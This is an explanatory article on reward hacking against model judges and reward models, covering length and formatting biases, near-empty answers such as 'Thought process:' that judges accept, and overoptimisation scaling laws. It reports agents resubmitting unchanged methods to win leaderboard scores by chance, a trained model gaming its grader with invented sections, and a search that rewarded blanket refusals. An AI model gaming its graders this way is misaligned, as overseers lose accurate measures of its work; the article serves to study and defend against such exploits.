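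The judge's written criticism helped the search raise its score. When MADE passed along only the judge's scores, the MatPlotBench average fell from 59.9 to 54.3. This was still above the baseline of 46.2, though that baseline used gpt-4.1-mini instead of the model named as MADE's creator. The same judge wrote the criticism and graded the charts, so the extra 5.6 points could reflect better charts, charts better suited to that judge, or both.

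MADE also applied very little search pressure, since four initial candidates and three rounds make at most 16 candidates per task. An exploit that takes dozens of edits to develop would not have appeared. Zhao and colleagues did not compare MADE with simply drawing 16 candidates and keeping the best. MADE is decent evidence that a short search can satisfy a judge's criteria, but it leaves open whether a long one would produce better work.

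### Searching over training recipes

A candidate can also be a method for training a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce alignment failures. Each search targeted one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, another model checked its code against the rules, and the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a shared leaderboard.

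The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each, the evaluator computed how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the recipe had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The evaluator then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a recipe that closed 50%, 50% and 0% of the gaps would score zero instead of the 33% an ordinary average would give. It also disqualified recipes that significantly lowered scores on three tests of general ability, but a drop could reach roughly 11 to 13 points before triggering this check. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning recipes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

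Model graders produced some of these scores. Chen and colleagues sort their safety scorers into fixed rules, language-model judges, and graders that read the transcript of a multi-turn exchange. They do not list which type each benchmark uses, but they give some examples. A fine-tuned detector scores one hallucination benchmark. Where a benchmark such as HarmBench depended on its own fine-tuned judge, they could substitute a stronger model after checking that it reproduced the original grading. The three general-ability tests use fixed rules.

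This qualifies one of the study's arguments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, responds that in its experiments "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper version's phrase, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is more accurate because people set the benchmarks in advance, but a model grader can also make systematic errors.

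The study's held-out checks are much stronger than MADE's. For each failure, the researchers held back a benchmark, stored under an account that the agents could not read. The top recipe beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then used the benchmark to choose among the leading recipes and tested the chosen one with Petri, a tool in which one model invents difficult conversations and a judge grades the worst behaviour in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the conversations and graded them. The recipes improved the Petri score in almost every comparison, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic acknowledges that Petri is only a proxy for misbehaviour in real use.

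Success depended on using several benchmarks. One team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning candidate closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark, and on another the model got worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

Above the middle of the leaderboard, higher scores also brought little further improvement in safety. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on recipes from different parts of the leaderboard, with grades from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a recipe near the middle got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7, with the difference between the two recipes within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the grades were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Four recipes for each of two failures are too few to establish a general pattern.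 The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

### Using the audit as the objective

A further experiment used the Petri score as the search objective. Twelve agents worked for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, with a judge grading 548 conversations per candidate on ten kinds of harm. The highest raw score was 48.02, but that model had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best candidate that passed the checks scored 21.61, and every candidate with a score between those two failed the check on refusals. A second run on a 72-billion-parameter model produced a similar result, and its four candidates with the highest raw scores had also become worse at school arithmetic.

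Refusing everything makes a model less likely to help with harm, so the judge's safety grades may have been right, but the objective gave no credit for being useful. The same judge detected the problem when the researchers had it grade refusals as well, a check they had set up beforehand because they expected this shortcut. The winning candidate still barely passed. On the refusal scale, where 1 is best, the limit was 1.024, and a candidate failed only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay above that. The winner's interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071.

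Chen and colleagues used the same type of objective on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 searching for training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% comes from the audit that the search was optimising, so it probably overstates the new recipe's performance somewhat.

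Unlike TPE or CMA-ES, an agent can reason about how its scorer behaves. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a re-run of a method that already worked.

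## Length, style and other surface features that judges reward

Length is the easiest surface feature to study because a program can count words. Much of the evidence comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that tests chat models on 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

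Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much one sentence in the prompt can change a model's win rate. When they told the baseline model to "Answer with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as it could without omitting anything necessary, the win rate fell to 22.9%. The request for detail raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, above an older version of GPT-4 that scored 15.8% without the request. A prompt search such as GEPA would probably find a similar sentence within a few rounds if this judge supplied the scores.

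### Taking length out of the score

Dubois and colleagues' remedy leaves the judge alone and corrects its verdicts afterwards. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the instruction:

P(judge prefers *m*) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(*d*) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Here *m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline and *x* the instruction, and logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The θ terms measure how good each model is overall. The γ term measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ terms measure how strongly each model's chances depend on that difficulty. In the middle term, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so the first extra paragraph counts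 for more than the tenth. The coefficient φ, estimated separately for each model, is the strength of the length effect.

The corrected score comes from setting *d* to zero, as if both answers had been equally long:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over *x* of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

If two models are equally good, the first and last terms are zero. With φ equal to 1, the regression predicts that the judge will prefer the model with longer answers 68% of the time if they are longer by one standard deviation, and 72% of the time if they are longer by two. When *d* is zero, the prediction is 50%.

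| Model | Concise: original win rate (%) | Concise: length-controlled | Standard: original | Standard: length-controlled | Verbose: original | Verbose: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

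With the correction, the normalised standard deviation over the three prompts fell from 25% to 10% across the tested models. The effect nearly disappeared for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1's gap between concise and verbose answers only fell from 15 points to 12. The corrected scores also ranked models more like Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.07).

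Open models trained on preference data lost the most under length control. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias. If so, developers did part of the search themselves by keeping whatever did well on the leaderboard.

A correction is part of the objective, so a search can exploit it too. A developer could make a model shorten its answers on exactly the instructions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the low scores to length, and setting *d* to zero would remove their effect from the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model before it attributes them to length.

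### More information or more words

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, dispute that judges reward length as such. They split the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers features that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of content in the response, measured by conditional entropy, and it normally grows with length. On this account, length raises the win rate because longer answers usually contain more information.

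In one experiment, they pasted each GPT-4 answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate against the original fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. The win rate rose when they asked GPT-4 for comprehensive answers that covered all relevant aspects. A prompt designed to increase both parts at once, which they call Quality Enhancement, raised GPT-4's win rate from 50.0% to 70.2% and GPT-3.5's from 15.5% to 29.9%.

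People preferred the fuller answers as well. Hu and colleagues had people and the GPT-4 judge compare GPT-4's answers under three prompts with AlpacaEval's standard answers. They then repeated the comparison with a method they call AdapAlpaca, which chooses an opposing answer of similar length from five sets, running from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000. The figures are win rates in per cent:

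| Prompt given to GPT-4 | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The uncorrected judge's scores were within about 5 points of people's verdicts, while the length-controlled scores were off by 24, 7 and 17 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because length control estimates the result at equal length, whereas the people in the first column compared answers of unequal length. Against people's verdicts on answers matched for length, length control is off by about 6, 2 and 10 points. AdapAlpaca is still more accurate, with an error of roughly one point, but it requires a new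 set of reference answers for every length range.

Comparing answers of matched length also helps to separate real gains from padding. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. DPO lengthened the smallest model's average answer from 204 to 283 words. The three models' win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, and most of that improvement remained when lengths were matched, with gains of 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points.

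### When a preference for length is a mistake

A judge is right to prefer a longer answer when the reader needs the extra information. A customer returning a broken appliance, for example, needs an address, a deadline and a list of documents. The judge makes a mistake when it rewards words the reader has no use for, or lets length outweigh correctness. If a customer asks whether the refund period is 30 days, one sentence is enough.

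*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether length affects how often reward models prefer correct answers to wrong ones. For each school mathematics question, it compares a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words and with a correct one padded to about 477. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did little better than chance with the normal answers but chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A search that uses such a model as its objective could learn to leave out the working.

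Fein and colleagues could reduce both faults by editing the reward model's internal state. They averaged the states that the model produces for padded answers and for concise ones, took the difference as a "length direction" *p*, scaled to length 1, and subtracted each new state *h*'s component along it:

*h*_new = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

Editing the models raised their accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when they picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, and lowered their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Both effects are small, but the edit does change the judge slightly.

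AlpacaEval's designers did not originally control for length because human annotators showed similar biases in the data the designers had analysed. That choice was defensible for measuring models whose developers ignored the score. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, systems exploited the judge's biases, and Dubois and colleagues doubt that the same methods would have worked on people.

### Tone, formatting, position and familiar phrasing

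Real reward models have also favoured a confident tone, like the one in the customer-service example. Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", to some answers and left others direct. All five of their reward models significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. A wrong suggestion in the user's message also made the models favour the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they had ranked correctly without it, depending on the model.

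Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models add or remove one formatting feature at a time and compared the scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading reward model on RewardBench 2. Over a broad mixture of requests, bold text raised the reward by 0.39, emojis lowered it by 2.20 and lists made no difference. On requests for how-to guides, lists raised it by 2.30. Part of that preference is surely right, since numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2026) exaggerated five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and found that preference models favoured the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time.

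A judge comparing two answers may favour the one it reads first or last. AlpacaEval randomises the order, so this bias helps neither model on average. Fein and colleagues found a related bias in reward models that score one text at a time. Moving the correct option among positions A to D in a multiple-choice question changed the models' results by 2% to 28%.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text that it, or a closely related model, wrote. Fein and colleagues measured something slightly different, whether rewards rise as text becomes more typical of a particular language model. For each answer, they computed the log-probability per byte under that model and subtracted the median value under nine others, so that text that is predictable under every model would not count as typical of one. The correlation between this difference and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute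 value, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Malik and colleagues had earlier found that reward models rank answers from their own base-model family slightly higher.

A search that uses one model family both to write and to grade may therefore reward familiar phrasing, but these figures suggest the effect is weaker than that of length or hedging. It may also be harder to remove. Fein and colleagues' subtraction method worked for length, hedging and position, but it could not remove deference to wrong suggestions without also weakening agreement with right ones. They expect a similar difficulty with familiar styles.

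### A model that learned its judge's preferred format

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, April 2026) describes a case in which models learned such features during training without anybody looking for them. Su trained four models with GRPO under four combinations of rewards, for 16 runs in total. One reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the model's answer to a HotpotQA question with a reference answer and gave 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o also regularly graded the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training.

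In one run, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct stayed near 5% for about 400 steps. It then jumped to about 95%, and the HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95% in the same period. None of the other 15 runs showed this pattern.

Su then checked whether the model's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training contained the reference answer or its significant words. The judge marked 47 of the answers (31.3%) as correct, well below the peak judged accuracy, and Su does not explain the fall. Only 10 of the 150 answers (6.7%) passed the word check, compared with 12 for the untrained model. About 40 of the 47 answers judged correct (85%) failed it. (Su's summary applies the 6.7% to the answers judged correct, but the results table gives it as a share of all answers.) A word match can miss a correct paraphrase, but only 12% of the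 untrained model's answers judged correct failed the same check, so paraphrase can't explain a figure of 85%.

Random error can't explain the false score either. Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five times, and the score stayed between 32% and 34%. Regrading the winner, which protects a search from lucky grades, would have confirmed the false score.

The model had started to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Su tested the effect of layout by having GPT-4o reformat answers from several models without changing their content. The share judged correct rose by 7 to 13 points for the models that had not learned this style. For the model that had, the share fell by 4 points on HotpotQA but rose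 by 10 on SimpleQA. The rise fits poorly with Su's view that the model had already found the best format for this judge.

The evidence for a formatting bias is fairly strong, but layout may not explain the whole effect. The invented context sections added content as well as formatting, and may have made wrong answers more persuasive. Su also doesn't report how often the reformatted answers matched the reference, so the reformatting model might have corrected a few of them.

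Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which contained many worked examples, with a five-line one and lowered the judge's temperature from 0.5 to 0. The problem has not returned in many further runs, but this could be luck, since it appeared in only one of the first 16. If each run had a one-in-16 chance of going wrong, 20 good runs in a row would happen 28% of the time.

### Near-empty answers that judges accept

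In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B judging whether each answer matched a reference. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting model surged.

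The researchers then tested judges with ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Range of averages across the five datasets | Worst response on any dataset |
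|---|---|---|---|
| Master-RM-7B (their repaired judge) | 0.1% | 0.0–0.7% | 2.9% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 0.0–5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 0.4–17.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 0.7–28.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 3.9–22.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 3.6–21.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 51.4–87.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 66.2–89.1% | 95.1% |

Different judges are most vulnerable on different datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 28% of empty responses to problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, but almost none to a collection of questions from many subjects. GPT-o1 accepted 0.4% of empty responses on the AIME problems and 17.6% on easier school arithmetic. A developer who tested either judge on only one dataset could easily have concluded that it was safe.

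Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. On 500 answers from a normal model, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. Normal models seldom answer a mathematics problem with just a colon, so the agreement test contained few or no such answers. Training produced thousands of them once the judge rewarded them.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, and taking a majority of five verdicts, did not reliably help. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference, worked much better for mathematics. On school arithmetic, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3%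 to 50.1%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers to build the repaired judge. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o mini write a worked solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten test responses. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples produced Master-RM-7B, which accepted 0.1% of the empty responses. Its judgments agreed with human judgments at a kappa of 0.90.

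The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, the same base model fine-tuned on only the original 160,000 answers, already had an average rate of 1.1%, down from the base model's 12.6%. The extra 20,000 mainly removed what was left, including an 11% acceptance rate for "Thought process:" on the open-ended questions. A search can also find triggers outside a fixed list of test strings. The researchers found more by looking for phrases with similar meanings, including "mental process", which fooled GPT-4o on 16% of school arithmetic questions. They left the study of reasoning cues at the end of an answer, such as signs of self-checking, to later work.

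### Searching for biases on purpose

Su and Zhao, Liu and colleagues learned about their judges' weaknesses only after a training run had exploited them. Wang and colleagues instead use automated search to look for a reward model's biases before anybody trains against it. Each candidate in their search is a description of a textual feature, such as "uses lists". For each one, a language model rewrites answers so that they have or lack the feature and otherwise change as little as possible. This gives two numbers:

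*R*(*A*) = average reward with feature *A* − average reward without it

*J*(*A*) = share of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the version with *A*

A feature counts as a bias when *R*(*A*) is above zero and *J*(*A*) is below one half, meaning that the reward model favours the feature but Claude does not.

The search starts with requests on a topic, several answers to each request, and the answers' rewards. A language model proposes features that seem more common in high-scoring answers. The program measures *R* and *J* for each feature, keeps those with the best combinations of high *R* and low *J*, and has a language model write variations. It then tests the remaining features on new requests with three different rewriting models, which reduces the risk that the result comes from one rewriter's habits. Wang and colleagues ran this search on 20 topics with the leading Skywork model.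 Seven topics yielded 17 candidates, and 10 of those passed the final test for both the reward model and Claude.

The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. It began with one sampled answer that happened to contain a typing error:

| Step | Feature | *R* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
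| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that maximised reward alone would probably have dropped them. This search kept them because Claude rated them so poorly, and two steps later it found a feature that the reward model favoured.

More worryingly, the search found that on questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured a short, uncited quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a feature they wrote themselves, which added specific false details about the made-up event, and it raised the reward by 2.52 on average. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size means a 93% chance that an annotator prefers the fabricated version, whereas Claude preferred it in 16% of pairs.

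Whether a feature counts as a bias depends on Claude's judgement, backed by a manual check. One of the ten confirmed biases is suggesting a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer "if the topic is causing distress", which many people would consider good advice. Evolution did better than drawing many proposals at once, but the researchers ran each version only once. They caution that a model trained against a biased judge may never pick up the bias. For example, ordinary language models hardly ever write triple spaces, so reinforcement learning might not produce enough examples to reward. An agent that deliberately tests odd features could find the ones a judge rewards much sooner.

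A later method, *RewardExplainer* (2026), uses human preferences instead of a second model's verdict, so it cannot count a quirk of Claude's as a fault in the reward model. It proposes explanations for each reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers. It keeps an explanation only if people preferred the answer the reward model did not choose, and if changing the feature named in the explanation, in either direction, changes the reward as predicted. With only 50 pairs, it can miss rare biases.

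## How true quality changes as search against a judge intensifies

A simple model shows how much a search loses by favouring candidates that the judge has overrated. Write a candidate's proxy score *U* as its true quality *X* plus the judge's error *Z*, and suppose that *X* and *Z* are independent and both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a candidate with proxy score *u* is then

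E[*X* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

where Var is the variance. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds. A candidate with a proxy score of 3 has an expected quality of 2, and the remaining point is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this identity and call the effect regressional Goodhart, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the ways in which targets fail.

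With the same two variances, best-of-*n* selection gives these averages for the winner:

| Candidates | Proxy score | True quality | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 60,000 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

As search intensifies, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by a growing amount, but its true quality also keeps rising. Anyone who knew the variances of true quality and judge error could correct for the overestimate, on average, by multiplying each score by two thirds. Under this model, the only reason to search less is to save computing power.

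### What makes quality fall

Quality declines only if the errors break one of the model's assumptions. For example, very large errors may be too common. Suppose a judge is exact except that one answer in 1,000 contains a quirk that adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its score, regardless of quality. The best of 16 answers will rarely contain the quirk, so its average quality is about 1.7. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the quirk and wins because of it, so average quality drops to about 1.2. Among 10,000 answers, one with the quirk nearly always wins, and average quality falls back to zero, the average for an answer picked at random.

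In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. If errors in the proxy score are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, demanding ever higher scores eventually brings expected quality back to the starting average. If the errors instead have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues also show that restricting how far a model moves from its starting point does not necessarily help when errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can stay close to that point while very occasionally producing an enormously overrated answer.

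Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found none. Rewards for text written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also used an optimiser to search for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable that training a model to produce it 1% of the time would move the model very far from its starting point and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence about two reward models from 2024 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models might differ and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

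Quality is more likely to decline when the judge's errors depend on quality. If the errors are independent of quality, selection can bring quality back to its starting level but not below it. A judge that rewards a confident tone can push quality below that level, because the tone makes the assistant assert refund rules that it should have checked. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they measured to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike the judge's training data, and the judge's scores are a weaker guide to the quality of those answers.

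Even a judge that misranks only a small share of answers can make true quality fall as search intensifies. Suppose a judge ranks the bottom 95% of answers correctly but reverses the order of the top 5%. A random answer has a 5% chance of falling in the misranked region. The judge's pick from 16 answers has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and its pick from 100 has a 99.4% chance. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) built judges of this kind from 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The average quality of the selected answers rose and then fell as *n*, the number of answers sampled, increased.

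Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, as best-of-*n* selection gets stronger, expected quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. They describe the rise and subsequent fall as inevitable, but their theorem also permits steady improvement.

They also state the theorem too broadly by applying it to any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose quality is 1 for the bottom 40% of a judge's ranking, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 up to the 99.99th and 0 above that. The winner's average quality is then 0.41 with one candidate, 0.09 with 10, 0.90 with 1,000 and nearly 0 with 100,000, so it changes direction twice. It is guaranteed to change direction at most once only when quality itself does so at most once along the judge's ranking. A developer who sees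 quality peak at one value of *n* therefore can't rule out a higher peak at a larger *n*.

### Measuring how hard a search has pushed

To compare searches of different strengths, researchers usually measure how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) · log[ π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ]

where π₀(*y*) is the probability of output *y* before the search and π(*y*) its probability afterwards. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If the search changes nothing, the divergence is zero.

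Best-of-*n* selection has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by the judge's score and give each a percentile *u* between 0 and 1. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The winner falls below *u* only if all *n* candidates do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so the winner's density is *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over winners. Since the winner's average log *u* is −1/*n*, this comes to

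KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For 16 candidates the result is 1.84 nats, for 1,000 it is 5.91, and for 60,000 it is 10.00. When *n* is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats.

The derivation assumes that the candidates are almost never identical. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula in general gives an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, which rarely repeat, but it can badly overstate the pressure from a search that keeps proposing the same few settings.

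### The founding experiment

Measuring the curve takes an enormous number of quality ratings, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same instructions.
2. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, marked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. It always chose the answer to which it gave the higher score.
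3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised the language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results.

They set the average gold score of the starting model to zero. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* followed

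*R* = *d* (*a* − *b* · *d*) for best-of-*n*

*R* = *d* (*a* − *b* · log *d*) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients *a* and *b* are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. The *a* term describes the early gain, and the *b* term describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain.

For best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, which reaches zero at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The gold score peaks there, at *a*²/(4*b*), and beyond that point further search is overoptimisation. With the invented coefficients *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4 nats or about 147 candidates:

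| Candidates | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is quite flat in this example. Sampling 16 candidates gives 90% of the maximum gain, and going from 147 to 1,000 loses little of it. At 60,000, a third of the gain is lost, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

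Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* law using searches of up to 1,000 candidates before running one with 60,000, which the law predicted well. Their law for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it can't be right for very light training. They kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. Its peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), so a modest change in *b* moves the peak a long way.

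Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. Divergence grows with the logarithm of *n* in best-of-*n*, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A KL limit tuned for one method therefore cannot be carried over to the other. The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score instead of divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before declining.

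These smooth curves are averages over many questions. For a single question, the gold score rises and falls erratically as the number of answers grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado (−0.34), and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole (0.55). The gold score in these experiments also comes from a model, and it is sometimes wrong. Here it was higher for the pothole answer than for the correct answer, a sponge.

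### What moves the peak

As the proxy judges grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the coefficient *b* fell smoothly for both methods. In the invented example, halving *b* to 0.125 would double the maximum gold score and move the peak from 147 candidates to about 24 million. Larger judges can therefore support much longer searches, although the trend does not show that any judge can support an unlimited one.

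Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A proxy that saw 2,000 comparisons four times had a test loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 after a single pass and 0.655 with 8,000 different comparisons.

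A 6-billion-parameter writing model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Unexpectedly, the gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and a newer study with language-model judges found a different pattern under some conditions.

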